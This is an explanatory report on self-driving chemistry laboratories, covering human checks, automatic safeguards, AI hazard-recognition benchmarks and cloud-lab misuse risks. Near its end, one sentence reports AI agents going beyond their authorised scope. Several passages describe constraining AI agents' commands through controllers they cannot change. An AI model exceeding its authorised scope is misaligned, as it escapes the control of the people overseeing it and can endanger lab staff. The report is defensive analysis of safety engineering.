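Sixteen people signed the 2023 A-Lab paper, but the work lacked a particular check. Before anyone announces a new compound, someone should try to explain the measurements with known compounds, including disordered ones and leftover ingredients. Leeman and colleagues use the term "positive testing strategy" for the alternative, which is to look only for evidence that the target is present.

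One human step arguably made matters worse. When a poor fit suggested disorder, the researchers replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version, refined the pattern again and still counted the result as a success. Leeman and colleagues note that most of these disordered versions were already in the standard database of known crystals. The poor fit was a warning that the prediction might be wrong, but the researchers tried to improve the fit rather than question the claim.

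For the correction, the group did make the missing check. They looked for any known compound that could account for the peaks, and compared its fit with the target's. Doing this from the start would not have slowed A-Lab much. Suppose an expert needs half an hour for each pattern. All 21 patterns a day would take more than ten hours, but A-Lab claimed only 41 successes in 17 days, or

$$\frac{41}{17} \approx 2.4\ \text{a day}$$

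which is a little over an hour's work. The robots could have continued with other targets in the meantime.

Checking only at the end protects the published claim, but by then errors may already have affected the search. A-Lab stopped working on a target as soon as the software reported success, so a false success also ended the search for a working recipe. Szymanski and colleagues reply that the software generally identifies the main compound in each sample correctly, which is all it needs to choose the next recipe. Their result of 36 out of 40 supports this, if one accepts their test.

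Dairaghi reports that A-Lab's newer analysis software flags ambiguous results for a human expert. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) covers 1,035 samples. Experts evaluated the software's identifications afterwards, and the team excluded nine samples because the refinement was poor.

The mistake isn't limited to one laboratory. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, a preprint from January 2026, makes a similar criticism of MatterGen, Microsoft's tool for predicting new materials. It says that such tools often misidentify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones, and that MatterGen predicted compounds that were already in its training data.

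### Advice during the search

People can also help earlier, by telling the software where to look. Dadfar, Alemdag and Kabay (2025), in *The Alchemist, the Scientist, and the Robot*, argue that SDLs for polymers need human intuition to set objectives and spot anomalies. One of their examples is Teflon, which, like Shirakawa's film, was an accident that mattered because someone investigated it. Roy Plunkett discovered it in 1938 when he looked into a waxy solid in a gas cylinder.

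Experience can also narrow a search. Chemists designing polymers for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in making chips, had to balance several properties at once, and even the experts tended to test small variations on materials they already knew. An algorithm that took this habit as advice would have searched the same small region faster.

Researchers often can't tell from a real campaign which effect was larger, because people change several things at once, as they did in the GPT-5 protein campaign. But a simple calculation can show when advice is likely to help.

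In the earlier yield example, recipe A scored 74 and recipe B scored 78, so the algorithm ran B next. Suppose a chemist believes that A's region is the better one, and the software adds a bonus to every recipe there. The bonus fades as evidence accumulates, and at experiment number *n* it is

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{60}{n}$$

At the tenth experiment the bonus is 6, which raises A's score to 80 and puts A ahead of B. By the sixteenth the bonus has fallen below 4, and B goes first again. If the chemist was wrong, the advice has delayed B by about six experiments, assuming the two original scores stay the same.

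Let *q* be the chance that the advice is right, *S* the number of experiments it saves if so, and *D* the number it wastes if not. On average the advice speeds up the search when

$$q > \frac{D}{S + D}$$

With 20 experiments saved if the chemist is right and six wasted if not, the chemist needs to be right only 23 per cent of the time to break even. If the chemist instead removes B's region from the search space, and the laboratory wastes 60 experiments before anyone reconsiders, that figure rises to 75 per cent. Expert opinion is therefore much safer as a suggestion that the laboratory can drop when the data contradict it than as a limit on the search. This comparison doesn't apply to safety limits, because the harm from a mistake there isn't measured in experiments.

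### When the wrong person answers

PNNL researchers compared the output of AutoLabs, their system of agents that writes instructions for a laboratory robot, with and without human help. They tried 20 arrangements of the agents on five test experiments and ran each arrangement ten times. According to R&D World, the results depended heavily on who was helping.

AutoLabs produced significantly better instructions when an expert systems engineer worked with it than when its agents worked alone. But the instructions were less accurate when non-experts answered its clarifying questions than when the agents used their own judgement. Requiring a person to confirm every unclear detail could therefore lower the quality of the work if that person doesn't know the answer, since they may feel obliged to give one anyway.

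The expert missed errors too. Some instructions lacked a stirring rate, some put the settings for vial caps on the wrong plate, and an unintended delay ruined a timed experiment. These are mostly omissions and slips in long lists of settings, and people are bad at spotting those. AutoLabs also checks its own protocols against a list of criteria, such as consistent units and correct transfers between plates, and a program is well suited to finding a missing stirring rate. The human reviewer's time is probably better spent checking whether the experiment makes sense.

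The evidence is limited to tests in one laboratory with one model of robot. For the three experiments that the robot did not fully carry out, the comparison is mostly about the quality of the written instructions, not the finished chemistry. AutoLabs also planned experiments that a chemist had already chosen, so the study doesn't show whether an expert would improve a closed-loop search.

### What researchers want to keep

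Many researchers want people to keep some tasks, whether or not experiments show that people do them better. In spring 2023, Hung and colleagues asked materials science researchers what they would like to automate and received 102 responses. Of the 55 who described the slowest step in their laboratory work, 64 per cent wanted to automate it. Of the 54 who answered a question about which tasks they would not want to automate, 26 per cent were comfortable with automating everything. The rest wanted people to keep at least one task, such as having ideas, designing experiments, interpreting data or adjusting a complicated experiment as it ran.

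These percentages represent about 35 people and 14 people. Even for a random sample of 54, the margin of error around 26 per cent would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{54}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points either way. And the sample wasn't random. Hung and colleagues advertised the survey by email and social media, and they warn that this may have biased the results. People who are interested in automation were presumably more likely to reply. The survey also predates most of the language-model agents that now run experiments, so opinions may have moved in either direction.

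The respondents with the most experience of automation had no concerns about trusting it, while those with less experience wanted a separate, manual way to validate the results. The A-Lab dispute began later the same year, and in that case the preference for manual validation was the sounder one.

Safety and researchers' happiness came last among the reasons to automate, well behind efficiency. Respondents even preferred not to automate tasks they considered unsafe, which surprised Hung and colleagues. One worry was that robots usually share a room with people and may not recognise a spill or leak that endangers someone nearby.

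Hung and colleagues add that many students may find watching and maintaining robots at least as dull as the bench work the robots replace. That boredom may be a safety problem, because people monitor poorly when nothing happens.

### The trouble with watching

Psychologists who studied factories and power stations recognised this long before SDLs existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is typically watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for long on a display that rarely changes, and they lose skills they don't use. Yet the operator has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

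A more recent review of systems that combine people and AI supports this view. In *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) report that poorly designed automation can make people complacent, erode their skills or overwhelm them with alerts. Even so, they want designers to keep people in the loop and engaged, without giving them more information than they can handle.

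Suppose a Level 3 laboratory calls a person about an anomaly at three in the morning. The person has to notice the alarm, work out what the machine has been doing and then act, all before any harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

If a sleeping chemist needs five minutes to wake up and log in, 15 to understand the situation and another five to act, the response takes 25 minutes. That is quick enough for a stalled tray of samples that will dry out by morning, but far too slow for a vial that is heating up by 2 °C a minute and will burst after another 20 °C, which leaves only ten minutes. The laboratory has to turn off the heat by itself and let the chemist decide what to do next.

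When something goes wrong, the time a person needs to understand the situation is easy to underestimate. A chemist who has mixed every sample already knows what is in the vials and what changed an hour ago, but a supervisor who last looked on Friday has to reconstruct this from a log. Better summaries of recent events might save more time than a louder alarm.

False alarms make a slow response more likely. Imagine a laboratory that runs 147 experiments a week, about A-Lab's pace, with a fault in 1 per cent of them. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the faults but also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the good experiments. The share of alarms that are real is

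$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16$$

That comes to about nine alarms a week, of which only one or two are real. After a month, a sensible person will probably assume the next alarm is false and go back to sleep. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

Genuine calls for help can be frequent too. Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9 per cent across A-Lab's stations over 18 months. If that were the rate per experiment, a lab running 147 experiments a week would need someone to step in about six times a week. The real number may be higher because each experiment passes through several stations. People can deal with an exception at one station while the others continue, which limits the disruption from a slow response.

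### Supervising a machine that interprets

At Level 4, where people also have to judge the machine's reasoning, over-trust is harder to detect than a missed alarm. If the first 50 explanations are sound, few people will read the next one with the same care. A chemist who has let software interpret diffraction patterns for two years may no longer be able to spot a wrong interpretation. The A-Lab dispute ended in a correction partly because some chemists still interpreted these patterns by hand.

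Asking people to review only the results that the software finds ambiguous saves a lot of effort. But it can't catch an error that the software makes confidently, such as a wrong identification when the right compound isn't on its list. A laboratory could add a random sample of confident results to the reviewer's pile. If 10 per cent of them are wrong, a review of 20 has a good chance of including at least one mistake:

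$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The reviewer has to look for other explanations, as people did with Adam's conclusion about the yeast gene BCY1, and not just confirm that the machine's explanation is plausible.

How badly supervision fails in an SDL is still uncertain. Bainbridge wrote about industrial processes, and Lazaros and colleagues draw on healthcare, vehicles, cybersecurity and other fields. There is no obvious reason why chemists would be better than other people at monitoring a system when little is happening, but their failure rates may differ because many laboratory faults develop slowly and cause little harm. The AutoLabs comparison measured how well people improved a plan while they were paying attention to it, so it doesn't show whether a supervisor would notice a fault after three uneventful weeks.

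### Repairing a laboratory from a distance

One compromise is to let the laboratory run on its own and have a person repair it remotely. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, from November 2026, tested this with a robotic arm. The operator sees through a camera on the arm's wrist and moves the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed, lifted and twisted.

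The team staged three faults. In one, a robot had stopped halfway through moving a vial. In another, a vial holder was missing, and the operator had to find it and put it in place. In the third, the robot had dropped a vial, which the operator had to pick up at an angle and return to its holder. Six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts, using two versions of the controls. One put all six kinds of movement on the knob, and the other moved two of the three rotations to separate keys.

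| | Everything on the knob | Two rotations on separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Successful repairs, all faults | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Successful repairs, interrupted transfer | 71% | 86% |
| Average time for a successful repair | Baseline | 25.6 seconds shorter |

The separate keys probably helped because it is easy to twist a knob slightly while lifting it. If a vial tilts in a tight holder, it sticks, and the robot's force limit stops the arm. The time saving is fairly well supported, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 37 seconds. The difference in success is less certain because, with roughly 43 attempts for each version, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

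Even with the better controls, about one attempt in five failed. If failures were harmless and attempts independent, a second try would raise the success rate to

$$1 - (1 - 0.804)^2 \approx 0.96$$

Failures in this experiment included collisions and an overstretched arm. In a real laboratory, a collision could break the next vial. A failed repair may leave the operator with a harder problem than the original.

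In a separate test, eight people steered the arm around obstacles until a marker on the screen lined up with one on the bench. Fewer than half of their first two attempts succeeded, mostly because people stretched the arm too far or moved it into a position from which it couldn't turn freely. By the sixth attempt, all eight succeeded. Eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31 per cent, so the result is better evidence of quick learning than of reliability.

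The team then demonstrated two routes and asked people to copy them. Success rates fell at first but recovered within a few tries. People who copied the route with several intermediate stops averaged 39 seconds, compared with 77 seconds without guidance. However, everyone did the guided attempts last, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

Quick learning is encouraging for remote repair, but it still takes practice, which brings back Bainbridge's problem. If a laboratory needs a repair once a month, its operators may never get six attempts close together, and their first real repair could come at night with an expensive sample in the gripper. Regular drills on staged faults would help, and the three faults in the study would be a reasonable start.

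Remote repair can save time and keeps the operator away from spills. An operator at home might take an hour to fix an 11 p.m. fault that would otherwise wait until 8 a.m. In a final demonstration, someone used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, tidy glassware, throw away sharp waste and wipe a to-do list off a whiteboard without entering the workspace. The team presents this as an illustration of what the arm can do, not as a measured result.

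All of these operators knew that something was wrong before they touched the controls, so the study measured how well people repair a fault, not whether they would notice it. An operator using a wrist camera can retrieve a dropped vial, but gets less information than they would in the lab, where they could also smell a leaking solvent.

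## Whether automatic safeguards can replace human checks

People can repair a fault remotely only if they know about it. In a laboratory where nobody works at the bench, machines have to detect the hazards that people used to see, smell or anticipate. Zhou and colleagues observe that robots in most SDLs still move without real-time error detection, so a laboratory can easily lose a human check before it has an automatic replacement.

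### Where the human checks disappear

A chemist at the bench reads the label before pouring, thinks about the recipe, and notices when a flask begins to froth. On Beal and Rogers's scale, these checks disappear at different levels:

| Hazard | Human check | When the check disappears |
|---|---|---|
| A misplaced bottle brings incompatible reagents together | The chemist reads the label before pouring | Level 1, when a robot draws from a position in a rack |
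| A recipe combines ingredients that react dangerously | The chemist thinks about each recipe | Level 3, when software picks the recipes |
| A reaction heats itself out of control | The chemist sees it start and cools the flask | Partly at Level 1, when the chemist can do other things; fully at Level 3, when the machine runs overnight |
| A spill or leak | Someone in the room sees or smells it | Level 3 |
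| A valid instruction is unsafe in the present state of the room | Whoever starts the run looks at the bench first | Level 3, when the machine starts its own runs |
| A new procedure has hazards that the old limits don't cover | Someone reads the protocol | Level 4, when the machine writes the protocols |

Valid instructions that are unsafe because of conditions in the lab may be the hardest for software to stop. For example, heating a plate to 80 °C can normally be safe but become dangerous when someone leaves a bottle of solvent next to it. The temperature is still within its limits, and the software may have no information about the bottle.

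Collisions between robots and people depend less on a lab's level of autonomy than on who is in the room with the robots. Fewer people means fewer chances of a collision, but a technician who comes in once a week to change a filter won't know the robots' routes as well as someone who works beside them every day. A collision could cause serious injury because these robots can be heavy; the mobile robotic chemist weighs 430 kilograms.

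### Accidents and near misses

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares SDLs with other autonomous technologies, such as cars. It argues that safety must become a priority as SDLs take on more kinds of chemistry, with safeguards against everything from near misses to catastrophic failures. A laboratory that makes thin films from a dozen familiar inks has fairly few hazards, but each new kind of reaction adds more. Tobias and Wahab recommend assessing the risks before SDLs are widely used, so that the findings can guide the choice of safeguards.

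*Safe-SDL* lists four kinds of incident in working SDLs. Reactions overheated under conditions an AI system had recommended. Robots collided because of a blocked sensor or an incomplete map. Misidentified materials led to incompatible mixtures, and departures from protocol weakened the containment of biological experiments. The list gives no places, dates or numbers, so a laboratory can use it to decide what to guard against but not to estimate how likely each incident is.

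*Safe-SDL* also describes an AI-directed synthesis that made the intended product along with an unexpected by-product of the same mass. Mass spectrometry couldn't tell the two apart, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The main harm was a failed experiment, but a system that has misidentified what is in a flask can't reliably check whether the next reagent is safe to add. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of the same mass by their structure.

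### Limits and checks before a run

The safeguards in *Safe-SDL* start from the operational design domain. The state of the laboratory is a list of numbers, *x*, which includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of the robots and the stock of each material. Each safety rule is a function that must not rise above zero, and the domain is the set of states that satisfy every rule:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : c_i(x) \le 0 \ \text{for every rule } i\}$$

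A safety rule might keep a vessel below 80 per cent of its rated burst pressure, or keep oxygen below 50 parts per million around a material that has to stay under inert gas. A rule can also combine several variables to exclude a dangerous region of a search space, but someone must first know that the region is dangerous.

Software is good at applying rules that cover the whole laboratory. For example, one rule in *Safe-SDL* limits the total energy in the chemical store:

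$$\sum_i m_i h_i \le E_{\max}$$

where *m* is the mass of each material and *h* is the energy that a kilogram of it could release. Suppose the limit is 300 megajoules and a solvent releases 30 megajoules per kilogram when it burns. Three campaigns that each order 4 kilograms would bring the total to 360 megajoules, although any two of them would be within the limit. A chemist who approves one campaign could easily miss this, while software that tracks the stock only has to add it up.

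Software can also check that every pair of materials in contact is compatible. A store of 200 reagents has 19,900 possible pairs, more than anyone could remember. But the same store has about 1.3 million possible groups of three, which a table of pairs doesn't cover. The check is also reliable only if each bottle contains what its label says.

*Safe-SDL* also requires simulating each operation in a digital twin before the real equipment moves. The simulation covers the whole operation because a mixture can pass through a dangerous temperature on its way to a safe one. In one example, an AI planner issues a command to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to about 300 °C, so the safety software rejects the command, and the planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

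*Safe-SDL* presents this as a case in which the safeguards prevented a runaway reaction, but gives no measurements from the laboratory. The new plan may also be less safe than it looks. Slow addition works best with an ingredient that the reaction uses up, because the heat then dies down soon after the pump stops. A catalyst isn't used up, so the reaction may continue with whatever reactants are already in the flask. An experienced chemist might have suggested adding one of the reactants slowly instead.

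A simulation is also only as accurate as its model of the reaction, and researchers often build SDLs to explore reactions that nobody has modelled. *Safe-SDL* recommends pessimistic assumptions about heat for such reactions until experiments justify better ones. This is sensible, but it puts the tightest limits on the most exploratory work, as Le Houx's plan for shared facilities does.

### Slowing a heater near its limit

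Even a good check before the run can't correct what goes wrong during it. For this, *Safe-SDL* uses a control barrier function, a mathematical way to keep a system inside a safe region by restricting how fast it may approach the edge. For a heater, the safety margin is the distance between the temperature *T* and the highest safe temperature:

$$h = T_{\max} - T$$

The temperature may then rise only as fast as the remaining margin allows:

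$$\frac{dT}{dt} \le \gamma\,(T_{\max} - T)$$

The constant γ determines how late and how sharply the heater slows down. Suppose the limit is 100 °C, γ is 0.1 per minute, and an AI agent keeps asking for 5 °C a minute:

| Temperature | Fastest rise allowed | Rise the heater gets |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 6 °C a minute | 5 °C a minute |
| 50 °C | 5 °C a minute | 5 °C a minute |
| 80 °C | 2 °C a minute | 2 °C a minute |
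| 95 °C | 0.5 °C a minute | 0.5 °C a minute |
| 100 °C | 0 | 0 |

The control software changes the agent's command only as much as it has to. Below 50 °C it changes nothing. From then on the temperature follows

$$T = 100 - 50\,e^{-0.1t}$$

where *t* is the number of minutes since the mixture passed 50 °C. It is at about 82 °C after ten minutes and 97.5 °C after thirty, and in theory it never reaches 100. The agent's reasons for wanting more heat make no difference. A person could do the same job with a dial, but probably not all night.

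The method works only if the controls are strong enough, which *Safe-SDL* states as an assumption. Suppose the reaction produces enough heat to warm the mixture by 4 °C a minute, and the cooling can offset only 3 °C of that. The temperature then rises by 1 °C a minute even with the heater off and the cooling at full power. The rule allows that rate up to 90 °C. Above 90 °C no available command satisfies the rule, and the mixture reaches 100 °C in another ten minutes, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, as most do. To avoid this, someone has to work out beforehand at what point the reaction would produce heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and keep the reaction well below that point.

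The rule also depends on the thermometer. If the probe slips out of the flask and reads 25 °C, the rule allows the heater to raise the temperature by 7.5 °C a minute, however hot the mixture really is. *Safe-SDL* recommends that independent sensors agree before any safety-critical step. A second probe in the same holder wouldn't be independent, because both could slip out together.

### Operations that stop halfway

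A power cut or a jammed pump can leave an operation half-finished, and the laboratory's records may then be wrong about what is in the flask. *Safe-SDL* borrows a solution from databases, which treat a bank transfer as one transaction so that money can't leave one account without reaching the other. If a robot has to add 10 millilitres of acid to a flask, the transaction has six steps:

1. The planning software submits the request, and the system logs it along with the reasoning behind it.
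2. The system reserves the pump and the flask so that no other program can use them, and records the current sensor readings.
3. It simulates the addition.
4. It checks the simulated result against the safety rules.
5. The pump adds the acid while sensors watch for departures from the prediction.
6. The system confirms that the flask now contains what it should, and releases the equipment.

If the pump jams after adding 4 of 10 millilitres of acid, the transaction ends in an aborted state. The system can't leave that state until someone acknowledges the failure and finds the cause. This is stricter than the restart rule in *La Agente Óptima*, which lets software retry a failed campaign once automatically. A retry is harmless after a dropped connection, but here it could bring the acid in the flask to 14 millilitres. If the records still showed that the first attempt had added nothing, the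 software would count only 10.

The comparison with databases is weakest for recovery after a failure. *Safe-SDL* refers to "appropriate rollback", but a robot can't take 4 millilitres of acid back out of a mixture the way a database can restore an account balance. The laboratory instead needs a safe way to wait, worked out in advance for each kind of operation. This might mean cooling and stirring one mixture until a chemist is available, or adding something to another to stop the reaction.

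### Interlocks and safe shutdown

Some safeguards have to work even when all software has failed. An interlock is a simple device that blocks or stops a machine under a fixed condition. It might cut power to a heater above a set temperature, or stop a robotic arm when someone opens its enclosure. *Safe-SDL* also relies on rupture disks and relief valves, which release the pressure in a vessel without any command from the control system.

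Simple safety devices such as relief valves are reliable largely because they do so little. A relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, even if nobody anticipated the cause. But it doesn't respond to a toxic product that forms at normal pressure or to a wrong reagent that hasn't started to react.

Some processes happen too fast for even a computer to respond. Flash Joule heating, which passes a burst of current through a material, can heat it above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the possible damage through design, such as by storing too little energy to cause a serious accident, or by choosing a thermal mass that keeps the temperature within what the materials can withstand even if cooling fails completely.

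Slightly more complicated safeguards are still simple enough for engineers to check mathematically. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of Safe-ROS, a control system for robots. One of its requirements is that the robot must stop within a set time whenever a sensor detects an obstacle within a certain radius. Software can check every sequence of inputs in a model of the controller and show that it always meets this requirement. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a few hundred successful stops, but it doesn't cover obstacles that the sensor fails to detect. These proofs also typically cover only a small part of a system's code.

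Shutting down a laboratory safely is difficult because switching everything off can itself be dangerous. A heater should usually go off, but a reaction that produces heat may need its stirrer and cooling to stay on, and a fume hood has to keep extracting vapour. Stopping a robot is probably safe when it is next to a person, but not when it would block the fire exit. Each device needs its own safe state, and some of those states depend on what is happening elsewhere in the room.

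### Watching the room

Cameras can detect some hazards that thermometers and pressure gauges can't. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system for a University of Liverpool laboratory that has three mobile robots. The system uses ordinary cameras to look for people who aren't wearing lab coats or who may have collapsed, and infrared cameras to monitor places such as hotplates. Vision-language models interpret the ordinary images and help decide where the robots should go.

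If someone isn't wearing a lab coat, the system freezes the robots and plays a spoken reminder, then messages staff if the person still has no coat on after ten minutes. If an infrared camera detects a temperature above a set threshold, the system alerts staff and tries to move the robots away, because their lithium batteries could make a fire worse. The group warns that without a connection between the safety system and the robots, the robots might keep working during a fire until someone shuts them down by hand.

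The group tested the system in simulation on recordings from the laboratory. In the peer-reviewed version, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report success rates of up to 88 per cent for spotting hazards (down from 97 per cent in the preprint) and 95 per cent for decisions about the robots.

The figure for decisions depends on how much information the models were given. In the preprint, two models given only a map marked with a fire or an accident found suitable places for the robots in 30 of 80 trials, and sometimes sent them close to the danger. With an added list of positions outside a safety perimeter, they succeeded in 63 of 80. Figures as high as 95 per cent come from the better results with this list. Because the list already excluded positions inside the perimeter, a simple program could probably have picked places from it without a language model. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues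 conclude that these models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions by themselves, but are promising for alerting people.

Speed is another reason to use image-based recognition of possible accidents only for alerts. The most accurate method took 6.7 seconds per image, and a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel more than three metres in that time. A faster sensor on the robot itself therefore has to prevent collisions.

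### How well AI models recognise hazards

A human expert can often spot what is wrong with a laboratory bench by looking at it. LabSafety Bench tests similar judgements in AI models by asking them to identify hazards, evaluate procedures and choose responses to emergencies in laboratory scenarios. *Safe-SDL* cites the benchmark's results as evidence that models often miss dangerous situations and that a laboratory therefore needs other safeguards. The results support having other safeguards, but they don't show that the ones in *Safe-SDL* would work.

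*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses pictures of a workbench, a sink and a fume hood taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Its 164 tasks are based on US workplace-safety rules and divided into four levels of danger. At the lowest level the robot may go ahead, at the second it should check its work, at the third it should stop and alert a person, and at the highest it should refuse.

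The group tested 33 models with multiple-choice questions and then with more open ones, in which a model had to list the hazards, explain the risk and plan a safe response. The same test gave these percentages for three leading models and for people with training in the field:

| | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0 | 77.1 | 76.4 | 73.2 |
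| Open questions, overall safety score | 87.3 | 52.6 | 53.7 | 51.2 |
| Match between hazards listed and hazards present | 87.8 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 33.0 |
| High-risk scenes rated correctly | 94.5 | 77.1 | 67.1 | 72.1 |
| High-risk scenes underestimated | 5.5 | 22.9 | 32.9 | 26.5 |

The third row is the number of hazards that appear on both the model's list and the experts' list, divided by the number that appear on either. If a scene contains four hazards, and a model lists three of which two are right, the match is

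$$\frac{2}{4 + 3 - 2} = 40\%$$

That is slightly better than the average result for the best of these models. A laboratory that relied on such a model to inspect the bench would get false warnings and still miss about half the hazards in a scene like this.

The gap between the first two rows matters when choosing a model. GPT-4o matched Claude 4 Sonnet on the multiple-choice questions but scored only 41.7 on the open ones. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than noticing a problem on a bench, and only the second skill would replace a person's glance around the room.

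Models also focused on solid, high-contrast objects and gave too little attention to transparent glassware. *RoboChemist* reports that earlier robot systems with vision-language models also struggle with transparent labware. A puddle of clear solvent is likely to be at least as difficult. Sharper images helped, and views from the robot's wrist were more useful for judging hazards than distant ones, so better cameras may partly solve the problem.

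The comparison with people has weaknesses. Experts wrote the reference answers, which gave people with similar training an advantage. A language model graded some of the answers, and Sun and colleagues found its scores too high. It gave GPT-4o's plans 78.4 per cent for feasibility, while only 32.9 per cent agreed with the experts' plans. The models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The benchmark measures what models recognise in a picture. None of them controlled a robot, so their behaviour in a working laboratory could be better or worse.

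The models did substantially worse when the group removed the safety rules from their instructions, so a laboratory should write such rules down. But OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its AI agents had gone beyond their authorised scope, so instructions alone are a weak limit. The laboratory should also enforce important rules somewhere the agent can't change them, such as in the heater's controller or the lock on the reagent store.

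### Which checks to hand over

*Safe-SDL* arranges its safeguards in layers, so that one can stop what another misses. If three layers each miss one hazard in ten, and their misses are independent, all three together miss only one in a thousand. But layers often share a blind spot. The rules, the simulation and the heater control may all use the same model of the reaction, for example. If a share *c* of hazards is invisible to every layer, and each layer misses a share *m* of the rest, then *n* layers miss

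$$c + (1 - c)\,m^{n}$$

With *c* at 2 per cent and *m* at 10 per cent, three layers miss about 21 hazards in a thousand instead of one. A fourth layer of the same kind reduces this only to about 20. Asking an experienced chemist what is missing from the rules would help more, because it could reduce *c*.

Automatic safeguards are already better than human checks where a sensor can measure the danger, someone has set the limit, and the response has to be quick or constant. They can hold a temperature, stop an arm, add up the energy in a store and check thousands of reagent pairs, equally well at any hour. If the sensors are sound, an additional human check adds little, and requiring a person to confirm every routine shut-off would make the laboratory less safe.

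People are still needed where nobody has yet written down the danger, such as when setting limits, reading a new procedure before its first run, or deciding what to do with a flask after an operation has stopped halfway. Someone should also look at the room before a long unattended run, since neither rules nor cameras can yet be trusted to detect hazards such as a bottle of solvent next to a hotplate. This check takes a few minutes and is much easier than watching a screen all night.

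In the meantime, AI models that watch the room can help if they are allowed to take only precautionary actions. A model might pause a robot or call a chemist, but not restart a run or override an interlock. Its mistakes would mostly waste time, although people would learn to ignore its alerts if too many were false. Even pausing requires that each device have a safe state to stop in.

The evidence needed to drop a human check is harder to get than *Safe-SDL* suggests. *Safe-SDL* would let a laboratory move from constant human monitoring to running by itself within strict limits after, typically, hundreds of operations without an incident. But a laboratory could complete 300 operations without an incident and still have an incident rate of about 1 per cent, which at A-Lab's pace would mean one or two incidents a week. The paper proposes useful measures, such as incidents per hour, false alarms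 and the time from detecting a hazard to acting on it, but reports no values for its own design.

A laboratory could learn more from the same 300 operations by having both the software and a chemist approve or reject each recipe, without showing the chemist the software's decision. If only one of them caught a hazard, the laboratory would have missed it without that check.

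## Misuse and responsibility when no person runs the experiment

Temperature limits and spill alarms protect a laboratory from accidents, but they do little to stop a customer who wants to make something harmful, because a dangerous product can form at a safe temperature. Removing people from the work also makes it harder to say who should be held responsible for harm, whether deliberate or accidental.

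### Skill as a barrier to misuse

Making a dangerous agent takes practical skill as well as knowledge. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and struggle to put it into words. Examples are keeping a sample free of contamination and seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Someone with good instructions but no hands-on training will often fail, which gives the public some protection.

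An automated laboratory could weaken that protection because its robots handle every customer's samples equally well. Most cloud laboratories still expect customers to write code or a detailed protocol. Tobias and Wahab think a service will eventually take orders in plain language, leaving fees and materials as the only barriers. They put the cheapest cloud-laboratory subscriptions at around $50,000 a month, which would deter many individuals but not a government.

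A rough model shows why hands matter so much. If *k* is the chance that a person's plan is right and *s* is the chance that they can carry it out, the chance of success is

$$P = k \times s$$

Suppose a novice has a 50 per cent chance of planning a difficult experiment correctly and a 10 per cent chance of carrying out the plan successfully, for an overall chance of 5 per cent. Perfect advice on planning would raise this only to 10 per cent. A laboratory that carried out 90 per cent of plans correctly would raise it to 45 per cent, even without better advice, provided that it accepted the order and could perform every step.

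Automation might also help people who are already experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI models connected to automated laboratories could learn from their own experiments, which would let a sophisticated group explore dangerous designs much faster. This speed is also a large part of the technology's appeal. Murugan (2025), in *The Risks and Rewards of Embodying Artificial Intelligence with Cloud‐Based Laboratories*, expects AI-run cloud laboratories to speed up the search for medicines and produce results in weeks instead of years.

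Language-model agents are also changing how experiments are planned. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on specialised biological software. The agents could begin to operate it, which might reduce the expertise a user needs, but starting to use a design tool is far from producing a working design.

The danger is probably still limited. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) point out in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* that a cloud laboratory could help only with developing and testing an agent. Producing it in quantity and turning it into a weapon would remain major obstacles. Customers also need laboratory experience to set a sensible objective and foresee where an experiment might fail, and robots can't yet perform every technique. In the AutoLabs tests, non-experts' answers made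 the robot's instructions less accurate, which supports the point about experience.

Few cloud laboratories exist. Longterm Wiki's *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors* summarises a study in which the research organisation RAND surveyed 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide. A forum post, *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, argues that exaggerating the danger could drive away allies that biosecurity needs. A small industry is easier to regulate, so now may be a good time to agree on checks.

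### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI advice can replace laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading language models with safety filters switched off, while the rest could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

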